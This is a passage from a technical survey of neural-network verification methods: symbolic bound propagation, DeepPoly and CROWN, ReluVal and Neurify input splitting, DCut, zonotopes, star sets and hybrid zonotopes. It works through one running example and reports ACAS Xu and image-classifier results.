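Forward propagation would also give the 3. Working backwards helps one layer later, where the example has g = ReLU(a₁ + a₂), which is stable, and h = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), which is not. The network's outputs are g + h + 1 and h, and the property is that the first always exceeds the second. Bounding the outputs separately gives [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which allow a difference as low as −1. Forward expressions also give −1, because they use h's lower line in the first output and its upper line in the second. Backward substitution starts from the difference, (g + h + 1) − h, so h cancels before either of its lines is used. This leaves g + 1, which is at least 1, so the property holds.

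Merging the final subtraction into the last layer, as Gowal and colleagues did for intervals, would also have fixed this case. But the same cancellation can occur anywhere inside a network when one neuron influences a later one along several paths. Backward substitution adds up the paths before picking a line according to the sign of the total, whereas forward propagation picks a line for each path before adding them up.

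### Choosing the lower line

An unstable ReLU has two valid lower lines in the triangle relaxation, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Keeping both would give tighter bounds, but a sum of k such neurons would then have 2ᵏ possible lower expressions. DeepPoly therefore keeps one line for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) arrived at the same rule for CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines as Neurify does. The area between the parallel lower line and the ReLU is a weighted average of the areas that the other two lines leave, so the better of those two never leaves more area than the parallel line. For bounds of −3 and 1, the parallel line leaves an area of 1.5 and the line a ≥ 0 leaves 0.5.

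On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the adaptive choice raised the average certified L-infinity radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but also raised the time per image from 9 to 17 seconds. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, for which Zhang and colleagues derived similar pairs of lines.

None of this tightens the bound in the running example. Its only unstable neuron is in the first hidden layer and enters the output once, with a positive weight, so CROWN and DeepPoly use the same upper line as Neurify and also get a bound of 1.5.

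### The cost of substitution

Backward substitution needs numerical bounds on every hidden neuron to choose its lines, so it has to run once for each layer. For layer k it multiplies back through k weight matrices, and with n neurons per layer each multiplication takes about n³ steps. Over m layers the total number of steps grows as m²n³, so doubling the depth quadruples it and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Forward propagation carries only one coefficient per input, so with n₀ inputs its number of steps grows as mn²n₀. For six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, these formulas give 4.5 million steps for the backward method and 75,000 for the forward one.

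Either figure is negligible for a single pass, but the backward method becomes very slow on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues certified networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute each on one processor core, but *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. To reduce this time, the paper divides the network into blocks and summarises each one, so that later substitutions can cross a block in a single step.

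In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues save time without losing any tightness. Partway through back-substitution, they use stored forward expressions to finish the calculation quickly. If the result already shows that a neuron is stable, its exact bounds no longer matter, and they drop it from the remaining steps. The speed gain was little or nothing on small networks, but up to 40% on ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet34.

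### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu's networks are far smaller. Each has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles describing the intruder's position and heading, and both aircraft's speeds. Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six hidden layers of 50. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system recommends the action with the lowest score.

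The system chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of two further quantities: the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100). The properties describe sensible behaviour in particular situations. Property 1, the one in Albarghouthi's example, sets an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

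These regions are much larger than the boxes used around an image. Property 7, for example, covers every direction, every heading and nearly every distance. A single pass over such a region leaves many neurons unstable and the bounds too loose to prove the property, so the verifier has to divide the region.

### ReluVal's search

ReluVal computes symbolic bounds for the whole region. If they do not prove the property, it runs the network on a sample point, by default the middle of the region, and stops if that point is a counterexample. Otherwise it halves the range of one input and repeats the process on both halves. It splits the input with the largest product of range width and the bound on the output's derivative with respect to that input. If a derivative never changes sign over the region, the output is highest at one end of that input's range and lowest at the other, so ReluVal checks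 only the two ends.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part saved compared with plain interval arithmetic. Symbolic expressions cut the average search depth (the number of successive halvings) by up to 49% and the running time by up to 99.99%. Time can fall much more than depth because a full search tree doubles in size with each level, so halving a depth of 20 reduces about a million boxes to about a thousand. Choosing inputs by derivative cut the running time by up to 96%, and the two-ends shortcut cut it by about 17%.

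Their main comparison was with Reluplex, which uses a logic-based solver. The table gives total times in seconds for six of the fifteen properties, along with Neurify's later results.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder; "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2: same situation; "clear" never scores highest | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
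| 3: intruder ahead and closing; "clear" not lowest | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 6: intruder far away; advise "clear" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7: large vertical separation; no strong turns | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 12: distant, slow intruder; advise "clear" | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

ReluVal's speedups over Reluplex ranged from 1 to 24,580, with a mean of about 2,300 and a median of 107, so no simple average describes them well. Wang and colleagues report an average of 200. ReluVal's total time over all fifteen properties was only about 8.5 times shorter than Reluplex's, because property 2 alone took two-thirds of ReluVal's time. Reluplex ran out of time on four properties, so the true ratios for those are higher. ReluVal's advantage was greatest on properties it could settle in a few minutes or less and almost disappeared on the hardest one.

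ReluVal also found counterexamples for all 40 ACAS Xu properties known to be false in one test, while a standard gradient-based attack starting from 50 random points found them for only 24. It can also map where a network fails. In a test where only the distance varied, it divided the range of distances into 262,144 pieces and proved that the network gave the right advice at every distance from 400 to about 6,402 feet, but not at every distance beyond that.

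### How much the hardware contributed

Part of the speedup came from parallel hardware. Once ReluVal has halved a region, different cores can work on the two halves independently. A solver like Reluplex is much harder to parallelize. The search tree is uneven, so at first a few cores worked on the deep branches while the rest sat idle. Wang and colleagues added a scheduler that assigns parts of the deep branches to idle cores.

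The ReluVal paper includes no single-core measurement of ReluVal and gives the number of cores as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Using 16 cores can speed up a search at most about 16 times. If Reluplex ran on one core, the hardware could account for all of ReluVal's speedup on properties 2, 3 and 9, which was 1, 2 and 7 times respectively. The hardware cannot explain the speedups of more than a thousand times on five other properties.

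Symbolic bounds can also help the solver. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) improved Reluplex's performance by passing it their bounds on the hidden neurons.

### Better lines and other ways to split

Neurify's sloped lines made it 0.8 to 45 times as fast as ReluVal on the same networks, with a mean speedup of about 16 (Wang and colleagues round this up to 20). Its total time over the fifteen properties was about a ninth of ReluVal's. It settled all 178 of its ACAS Xu checks within an hour each, proving 141 and finding counterexamples for the other 37. The speed comparison is approximate because the times for ReluVal and Reluplex match those in the earlier paper to the hundredth of a second, so they probably come from the earlier runs.

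Other researchers have kept refining input bisection for this benchmark. In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz give each selected neuron a fresh variable, so that later layers can cancel repeated uses of the neuron even when its expression in terms of the inputs is loose. Their solver, DPNeurifyFV, was faster on ACAS Xu than the leading tools they compared it with.

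Because halving input ranges works badly on images, Neurify splits on unstable neurons instead and uses a linear program to look for a violation in each case. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could shift by up to 5 brightness steps, Neurify left 58 of 100 images unresolved using its bounds alone and 12 when it also used splitting.

The choice of which neuron to split also matters. VeriNet, by Henriksen and Lomuscio in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, uses Neurify's parallel lines but stores one expression per neuron. That expression assumes that every earlier unstable neuron sits on its lower line, and a separate table records how much each of those neurons could shift the result if it sat on its upper line instead. In the running example, the expression is ½(x + y) and the recorded error is ½, which gives 1.5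 again. VeriNet uses the table to find the neuron that contributes most to the looseness of the output and splits it first, whereas Neurify worked through the layers in order.

On fully connected digit classifiers, VeriNet was about ten times faster than Neurify at proving most of the properties that needed splitting. It also found every counterexample in under a second, including several that Neurify failed to find in an hour. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute almost all of the improvement in finding counterexamples to a gradient search that starts from the false counterexamples produced by the relaxation, since VeriNet needed to split in only one of those cases.

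### Why halving the inputs never reaches 1

Neuron splitting also solves the running example, which input bisection cannot. Consider the box in which x runs from 1 − p to 1 and y from 1 − q to 1. The unstable neuron's pre-activation y − x then lies between −q and p, so the slope of its upper line is p/(p + q). The upper expression for the output is largest at x = y = 1, where it equals

1 + pq/(p + q).

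This exceeds 1 whenever p and q are positive. However many times a verifier cuts the square parallel to its sides, one of the resulting boxes has its top corner at (1, 1) and has positive width and height, so its bound is above 1. ReluVal's constants give a looser bound of 1 + p.

Splitting the inputs tightens the bound. Halving both inputs gives four boxes. Two of them touch the line y = x only at a corner, so the neuron is stable there and the bound is exact. The lower-left box has a bound of 0.75. Only the box next to (1, 1), with a bound of 1.25, still needs splitting, and the next round lowers the bound to 1.125. Wang and colleagues proved in general that the excess shrinks towards zero in proportion to the width of the boxes. A property that holds with some margin will therefore be proved eventually. For example, six rounds are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.01. A limit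 of exactly 1 has no margin, so the search never ends.

(ReluVal's two-ends shortcut might rescue this example. The output never falls as x or y increases, so its maximum must be at x = y = 1, where it equals 1. However, both derivatives are zero in part of the square, and Wang and colleagues state the shortcut only for derivatives that are always positive or always negative.)

A single cut along y = x completes the proof by making the neuron stable on both sides. The symbolic output is then exactly y above the line and x below it, and neither exceeds 1. The same cut did not tighten the plain interval bounds, so the proof needs both the symbolic expressions and the slanted cut.

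### DCut

Hjort and Rezine built a verifier, DCut, that splits the input region along the boundary where the symbolic expression for an unstable neuron's pre-activation equals zero. Deeper in the network, a neuron's lower and upper expressions differ, so the split can produce three parts: one where the neuron is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and one between them where its state is still unknown.

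Symbolic propagation works on boxes, but a slanted cut produces parts that are not boxes. DCut therefore rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, then uses linear programs to check that each part is not empty and to find its range along the new axes. In the running example, the new axes follow y − x and y + x. The upper triangle does not fill its box in these coordinates, so the first pass over that box again gives an upper bound of 1.5. But the neuron is now known to be active. DCut records this, runs a second pass in the original coordinates, and gets y, which has an upper bound of 1.

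Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks, counting each pairing of a network with a property as one instance. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of instances. It proved one instance of property 3 with 64 verified subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal, and one instance of property 1 with 17,532, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal.

Yet DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances. Its linear programs are far smaller than an encoding of the whole network because they involve only the five inputs and the cuts made so far. But a forward pass through 300 neurons takes even less computation, so ReluVal can examine many more boxes. Most instances were easy in any case. DCut finished 90.62% of all instances in under ten seconds, and those took 0.69 seconds on average.

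The cuts may also account for only part of the drop in subproblems, because DCut uses Neurify's sloped lines. If the copy of ReluVal in the comparison used the constants from its original paper, some of the reduction came from the better lines. Testing ordinary bisection with the same lines would separate the two effects. Hjort and Rezine suspect that slanted cuts help most when a property depends on a strong relation between a few inputs, as in the running example. They suggest trying methods that need less computation first and keeping DCut for such cases.

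## Zonotopes and star sets

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric descriptions of the values that a layer's neurons can take together. A verifier can propagate a zonotope through a network without a solver, as ReluVal and Neurify do with symbolic expressions, but the zonotope loses some tightness at each unstable ReLU. A star set can represent each ReLU exactly or with the triangle relaxation, but the verifier has to solve linear programs to get bounds from it.

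### Affine arithmetic

Zonotopes come from affine arithmetic, a refinement of interval arithmetic that dates from the 1990s. It writes each uncertain quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which are variables that can take any value from −1 to 1. In the running example,

x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

Quantities that depend on the same source of uncertainty share its noise term. In x − x, the shared term e₁ cancels, so the difference is exactly 0.

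A zonotope is the set of points that several such expressions produce together as the noise terms vary. In vector form it is

c + e₁g₁ + … + eₚgₚ, with every eᵢ in [−1, 1],

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₚ are the generators. The shape is always symmetric about its centre. A box is a zonotope with one generator for each axis, so the usual L-infinity region needs no approximation.

A layer's linear step turns the centre into Wc + b and each generator gᵢ into Wgᵢ. The result is a zonotope containing exactly the points that the step can produce from the old one, so linear steps lose no tightness. This takes about as much work as running the step once for the centre and once for each generator, which is 785 runs for an image with 784 varying pixels. A neuron's bounds are then its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so finding them requires no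 search.

### A new noise term for each unstable ReLU

An unstable ReLU bends the set, so the result is no longer a zonotope and the verifier has to enclose it in one. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, introduced DeepZ, a verifier that encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines of slope λ. The difference ReLU(z) − λz is 0 at z = 0 and rises on both sides, to −λl at the lower bound and (1 − λ)u at the upper bound. The vertical gap between the lines must be at least the larger of these two values. Increasing λ raises −λl and lowers (1 − λ)u, so the gap is smallest when they are equal. This happens at λ = u/(u − l) and gives a gap of −ul/(u − l).

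DeepZ places the neuron's new expression halfway between the lines and covers the distance to each line with a new noise term:

a = λz + μ + μe_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Singh and colleagues proved that no other zonotope encloses a smaller area if only this neuron's expression changes. The zonotope's area is u·|l|, twice that of the triangle.

In the running example, the unstable neuron's pre-activation is y − x = 0.5e₂ − 0.5e₁, with l = −1 and u = 1. This gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so

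a = 0.25 − 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

Adding x gives the output

0.75 + 0.25(e₁ + e₂ + e₃),

which ranges over [0, 1.5]. The lines are the same as Neurify's, and so is the bound.

The looseness comes entirely from e₃. In the real network, x and y determine e₃, because the exact ReLU output requires e₃ = 2|y − x| − 1. The zonotope drops this dependence and lets e₃ vary independently. The formula gives 1.5 only when all three noise terms equal 1, but e₁ = e₂ = 1 means x = y = 1, where the true value of e₃ is −1. With that value, the formula gives the correct output of 1.

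Although e₃ is loose, later layers share it, so it can cancel. This is an advantage over Neurify's separate upper and lower expressions. In the example that introduced DeepPoly, forward symbolic intervals could not prove that g + h + 1 exceeds h, because they used different lines for the two copies of the unstable neuron h. A zonotope is also propagated forwards, but it has a single expression for h, including the noise term, so the subtraction removes h completely and leaves g + 1. DeepZ's rule gives g a lower bound of −0.75 (the true minimum is 0), so the difference is at least 0.25 and the property holds.

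### AI2 and DeepZ

AI2 was the first verifier to apply zonotopes to sizeable networks. It used abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis for computing with sets of values instead of single values. At an unstable ReLU, AI2 cut the zonotope at z = 0, enclosed each part in a zonotope, applied the ReLU to both, and enclosed the two results in a single zonotope. Each enclosure could add points that the network never produces, and the last one was slow to compute.

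Singh and colleagues compared the two on a fully connected digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons. DeepZ proved substantially more images robust than the other method did, and took less time. It proved the same share of images robust as Fast-Lin, which uses the same parallel lines, and was up to 2.5 times as fast.

On larger networks, DeepZ's running time depended on the number of unstable neurons as well as the total. For a convolutional digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3 increased the average time from 5 to 7 and then 17 seconds, while the share of images proved robust fell from 97% to 79% and then 37%. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable, and each adds a noise term that every later layer has to process. A network with 88,500 hidden neurons took 133 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, and DeepZ again proved 97% of images robust. These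 percentages are high partly because the networks were trained with DiffAI, a certified-training method that made them easier to verify. Even with such training, DeepZ proved only 50% of images robust on a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, at ε = 0.006.

DeepZ also handles the smooth, S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions. It draws parallel lines through the two ends of the curve, using the smaller of the slopes at those ends. A sigmoid neuron is never stable in the way a ReLU can be, so every neuron whose input varies adds a noise term. The running time therefore hardly changes with ε. On one pair of convolutional digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 82% of images with sigmoids and 33% with tanh.

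### Reducing the number of generators

A zonotope for n neurons with p noise terms needs n × p coefficients, and p never falls unless the verifier removes terms. Order reduction does this by enclosing the zonotope in another with fewer generators. (The order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions.)

The simplest version replaces a group of generators with a box. For each neuron, it adds up the absolute values of the group's coefficients and makes the total the coefficient of a new noise term for that neuron alone. This saves memory only if the group has more generators than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 5,000 noise terms. Keeping the 1,000 longest generators and boxing the other 4,000 leaves 2,000 noise terms, which cuts the number of coefficients from five million to two million.

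Boxing brings back some of the dependency problem, and how much depends on which generators are boxed. In the running example, once y is no longer needed, e₂ and e₃ affect only a, so merging them into one term, 0.5e₄, leaves the output bound at 1.5. Boxing e₁ along with them gives a = 0.25 + 0.75e₅, which no longer shares a generator with x. The output bound then rises to 2, the same as with plain intervals, although the zonotope has two generators either way.

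### Star sets

A star set also has a centre and a list of vectors, but its coefficients can obey any set of linear inequalities. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the set of points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

The vectors v₁ to vₘ are the basis vectors, and the matrix C and vector d define the inequalities. If the inequalities only require each αᵢ to lie between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. With suitable inequalities, a star can be any bounded polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

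Both operations that a ReLU network needs are easy with stars. A linear step changes only the centre and basis vectors, as with a zonotope. Cutting the star along a plane, such as z = 0, only adds one inequality. Zonotopes don't allow such cuts in general, because the piece left after a cut is usually not a zonotope. Liu and colleagues note that polytopes written directly as inequalities on the neurons' values are easy to cut but hard to put through a linear step.

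### Exact stars

The exact method splits the star in two at each unstable neuron. In the part where z ≥ 0, the neuron keeps its value. In the part where z ≤ 0, the method sets the neuron's entries in the centre and basis vectors to zero. Both parts then continue through the network as separate stars.

The running example starts with e₁ and e₂ as coefficients, each between −1 and 1. Its one unstable neuron produces two stars:

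- one with the extra inequality e₂ ≥ e₁ and output 0.5 + 0.5e₂, which is y;
- one with e₂ ≤ e₁ and output 0.5 + 0.5e₁, which is x.

Each has the output range [0, 1], so the property holds. This is the same case split that branch and bound makes on a neuron, but applied to every unstable neuron, whether or not the proof needs it.

With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ stars, but many combinations of neuron states cannot occur. On one ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, Tran and colleagues found that the region for property 3 produced only 421 stars. One reason is that the input space has only five dimensions. The 50 neurons in the first layer each make one straight cut through the input region, and 50 such cuts divide a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of 50 neuron states.

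Because every output star keeps the coefficients of the input star, the exact method can also find all the counterexamples. For a deliberately false property on that network, 60 of the 421 stars reached forbidden outputs. Adding the violation condition to each star's inequalities and using the input star's centre and basis vectors gave every input that violates the property. This took 0.99 seconds once the stars had been computed. The complete set shows where a network fails and can supply further training examples.

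### Approximate stars and the linear programs they need

The approximate method keeps one star throughout. At each unstable neuron it adds a new coefficient for the neuron's output and the triangle relaxation's three inequalities. In the running example these are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ y − x, and a ≤ 0.5(y − x + 1).

The output x + a is largest at x = y = 1, where a can be 0.5, so the bound is still 1.5. Only the triangle's top edge affects this bound, and the other methods already use that edge.

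The advantage appears when a bound depends on both lower edges. For example, if a later layer computes 3·ReLU(z) − z with z in [−1, 1], the true minimum is 0. DeepPoly keeps one lower edge and gets −1 at best, and DeepZ's parallel line gives −0.5. The approximate star keeps both lower edges, so 3a − z, where a is the relaxed value of ReLU(z), must be at least −z and at least 2z, which gives a minimum of 0. A star can keep both edges because it passes the inequalities to a linear-programming solver instead of listing the possible lower expressions.

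That solver accounts for the extra time. Finding one neuron's exact range within a star takes two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. The programs also grow with depth, since each unstable neuron adds a variable and three inequalities. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the final star would have 305 variables and 910 inequalities.

NNV, the verifier that Tran's group built around star sets, therefore tries to solve fewer linear programs. *NNV* (2020), the tool's own paper, describes improved algorithms for this. One way is to treat the star as a zonotope first and compute rough bounds in closed form. If these bounds show that a neuron is stable, NNV doesn't need its exact range. NNV can also accept looser bounds to save time. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV to explain classifiers' decisions,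 calls this option a "relaxed star". A parameter sets how far the relaxed star may exceed the true set, and a value of 0 gives the ordinary approximate star.

### Zonotopes and stars on the same networks

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 ACAS Xu cases in which the property holds. The approximate methods made a single pass over each region without splitting it. The medians below come from their individual times.

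| Method | Processor cores | Proved, of 17 | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope (DeepZ's rule) | 1 | 5 | 0.07 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Approximate star | 1 | 14 | 5.8 |
| Exact star | 90 | 17 | 33 |
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 585 |

The approximate star proved nearly three times as many cases as the zonotope but took about 80 times as long. Whether the extra proofs justify the extra time depends on what else the verifier could do with it. In the 5.8 seconds the star took, the verifier could run the zonotope method on about 80 smaller boxes, and ReluVal's results show how much splitting can achieve on these networks.

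The comparison with DeepPoly is less informative about speed. Tran and colleagues reimplemented DeepPoly and DeepZ inside NNV, and they describe DeepPoly as solving linear programs to bound the neurons, but DeepPoly's back-substitution uses a closed form.

The exact method's average speedup over Reluplex was about 19-fold, but it ran on 90 cores and Reluplex does not run in parallel. In the one case timed on a single core, the exact star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. The star method's time fell to 80 seconds on 10 cores and 31 seconds on 90. Its advantage in that case therefore came from how easily stars can be processed in parallel, with diminishing returns by 90 cores.

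Comparing stars with an older exact method that used polytopes written as inequalities is a fairer test of the representation itself, since both ran on 90 cores. The older method failed to finish seven of the 17 cases within an hour, and stars were 36 to 80 times as fast on the other ten. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a method based on face lattices, which record how a polytope's corners, edges and faces fit together, outperformed exact stars on ACAS Xu.

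The results were different for image classifiers. Tran and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove a digit classifier robust around one image.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timed out |
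| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timed out |

The approximate methods differed by at most 24%, and not at all with a single hidden layer, where no later ReLUs can compound the errors. The exact method ran out of memory above 0.0058 on a 140-neuron network, though it had handled 300 neurons on ACAS Xu. The 140-neuron network has 784 varying inputs instead of five, so far more combinations of neuron states can occur.

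### ImageStars

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, adapted star sets to image networks by storing the centre and each basis vector as an image. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, which is a linear step. The verifier can therefore apply the filters directly to the centre image and, without the bias, to each basis image, instead of writing the layer as one very large matrix.

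Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch of pixels. If more than one pixel could be the largest, the exact method makes a separate star for each candidate. The approximate method instead adds a new coefficient that must be at least as large as every candidate and no larger than the highest upper bound in the patch.

The running example can also be written as a max-pooling layer over two pixels, x and y. The approximate rule then adds a coefficient m with m ≥ x, m ≥ y and m ≤ 1, which gives the exact output range [0, 1]. Writing the same function with a ReLU gave an upper bound of 1.5. But at x = y = 0 the max-pooling rule is looser, allowing outputs up to 1, while the triangle relaxation allows them only up to 0.5.

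Tran and colleagues estimated that finding the exact range of every pixel in a single 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours, at 0.01 seconds per linear program. Their tool first computes quick bounds from the coefficients' ranges alone, then solves linear programs only for the pixels that these bounds leave undecided. Even so, the linear programs in the max-pooling and ReLU layers took most of the time on VGG19, a large 19-layer image classifier, while the convolutions took little.

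They tested three convolutional digit classifiers on 100 images each. In each image, the attack darkened the brightest pixels (25 on average in the setting below), each to any value from 0 to 0.5% of its original brightness.

| Network | DeepPoly proved | ImageStar proved | DeepPoly time (s) | ImageStar time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 72% | 73% | 18 | 26 |
| Medium | 69% | 90% | 302 | 103 |
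| Large | 81% | 99% | 1,872 | 123 |

The DeepPoly figures again come from a reimplementation in NNV. A reimplementation of DeepZ proved no image robust on any of the three networks, and it needed 93 seconds for an image that took the approximate ImageStar 0.74 seconds. The paper's appendix tests the original DeepZ software on a CIFAR-10 network. On the largest regions, DeepZ proved 44 of 48 images robust in 129 seconds, and ImageStar proved 46 in 468 seconds. On the smallest regions, both proved all 48, with ImageStar taking 78 seconds and DeepZ 115. The networks and attacks differ from those in the main experiment, but the zonotope method's total failure there is probably due more to the reimplementation than to zonotopes.

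The paper's largest networks, VGG16 and VGG19, are among the largest that any exact method has handled. VGG16 has 138 million parameters. But each input region was only a tiny segment of the straight line between a photograph of a bell pepper and an adversarial version of it, so one coefficient described the whole region. Each segment was at most two ten-millionths of the distance between the two images. On VGG16, the exact and approximate methods each took about a minute. On VGG19, at 98% of the way to the adversarial image, the exact method found an input that the network labelled a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown".

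Tran and colleagues conclude that every method of this kind, theirs included, can handle large networks only for small input regions. Memory is one obstacle. If 100 neurons in VGG19's first ReLU layer are unstable, the star entering the next layer needs 100 extra basis images of 224 × 224 × 64 values each, which take up about 2.4 gigabytes.

### The tools in 2026

The set-based tools have since become branch-and-bound verifiers that use sets to bound each case. nnenum follows one star at a time through the network and leaves the other half of each split for later, so it never stores all the stars together. Ladner and colleagues describe it as combining several levels of abstraction without giving up completeness. It first tries sets that take less computation and splits a star only when those fail to prove the property. In the 2020 competition, it was the only tool to settle every ACAS Xu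 instance, each in under ten seconds.

NNV also starts with the methods that need the least computation. It first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star, then an approximate star that uses zonotope bounds to filter out stable neurons, and finally exact stars where feasible. Its developers have written a Python successor, n2v, that solves linear programs in batches.

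PyRAT and CORA rely on zonotopes instead. PyRAT offers several kinds of zonotope and accounts for rounding errors when it runs on CPUs. It splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones. In 2026 its team extended it to properties that involve several networks or several inputs. Zonotopes suit this task well because the outputs of two networks that receive the same input share noise terms, which can cancel when the verifier subtracts one output from the other.

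CORA splits inputs and neurons together, and uses the property to shrink the input region. To see how this shrinking can work, suppose the property in the running example is that the output never exceeds 1.25. A violation would need 0.75 + 0.25(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) > 1.25, so e₁ + e₂ + e₃ > 2. Since no term can exceed 1, both e₁ and e₂ must be positive, and any counterexample must have x and y above 0.5. A second pass over that quarter of the square gives an upper bound of exactly 1.25, which completes the proof without a split. For the original limit of 1, the same argument shows only that each term exceeds −1, which does not usefully shrink the input region.

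Zonotopes benefit more from graphics processors than star sets do. Their linear steps are matrix multiplications, so CORA and PyRAT can process many boxes at once on this hardware. Of the star-set tools, nnenum entered the 2026 competition on a machine without a graphics processor, and NNV used its graphics processor only for a separate method that gives probabilistic guarantees.

Sets are also useful for verifying control systems, a use that bounds on a single property do not cover. In these systems, a network's output steers a car or an aircraft, whose new position becomes the network's next input. To check many steps, a verifier needs the whole set of possible positions after each one, and any looseness carries over to the next. NNV and CORA both handle such loops. According to *NNV*, when the controlled system is linear, stars prevent the rapid growth in looseness that its older polytope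 method suffered.

### Polynomial zonotopes

An ordinary zonotope discards any dependence that a linear expression cannot represent. A polynomial zonotope keeps some of it by allowing powers and products of noise terms, such as e₁² and e₁e₂. The resulting set can have curved sides and need not be convex.

The running example shows both the gain and the difficulty. For z between −1 and 1, the curve 0.5z + 0.5z² lies below ReLU(z) by at most 0.125, whereas DeepZ's parallel lines are 0.5 apart. With this curve, the output of the network lies between

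0.5(x + y) + 0.5(y − x)²

and the same expression plus 0.125. The expression's maximum over the square is 1, so the output bound is 1.125, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary zonotope.

Finding that maximum is harder than it looks. Written in noise terms, the output is

0.5625 + 0.25(e₁ + e₂) + 0.125(e₁² − 2e₁e₂ + e₂²) + 0.0625e₃.

If a verifier bounds each term separately, as it would for an ordinary zonotope, it allows e₁e₂ to be −1 while e₁ and e₂ are both 1. The resulting bound is 1.625, which is worse than the ordinary zonotope's. The dependency problem now occurs in the final step instead of at the ReLU. Splitting the ranges of the noise terms reduces it but requires more passes.

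The expressions also grow quickly. Squaring a sum of p noise terms gives p(p + 1)/2 different squares and products, which is 307,720 for 784 pixels. If every layer uses a quadratic curve, the highest power doubles at each layer. A practical verifier therefore has to simplify the polynomials as it goes, which loosens them. So polynomial zonotopes suit small control networks better than image classifiers.

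### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope adds binary terms, each either −1 or 1, and linear equations that the noise terms and binary terms must satisfy together. Each choice of the binary terms gives a polytope, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary terms can describe a union of up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

One binary term is enough to represent an unstable ReLU exactly. Split its pre-activation into a positive part r and a negative part s, so that z = r − s and neither part is below zero. Then add a binary term b with

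r ≤ u(1 + b)/2 and s ≤ −l(1 − b)/2.

If b = 1, then s = 0 and r = z. If b = −1, then r = 0 and z = −s. In both cases r equals ReLU(z). An extra noise term in each inequality acts as a slack variable, turning the inequality into an equation. In the running example, the output x + r is y when b = 1 and x when b = −1, so its range is exactly [0, 1].

One set now replaces the two exact stars, and its description grows linearly with the number of unstable neurons. But finding the set's maximum, or checking whether it contains a forbidden output, can again take exponential time, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program over the binary terms. If b may instead take any value between −1 and 1, the two inequalities combine into r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle. The problem becomes a linear program, and its bound for the running example is again 1.5.

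## Exact encodings with integer variables and logic solvers

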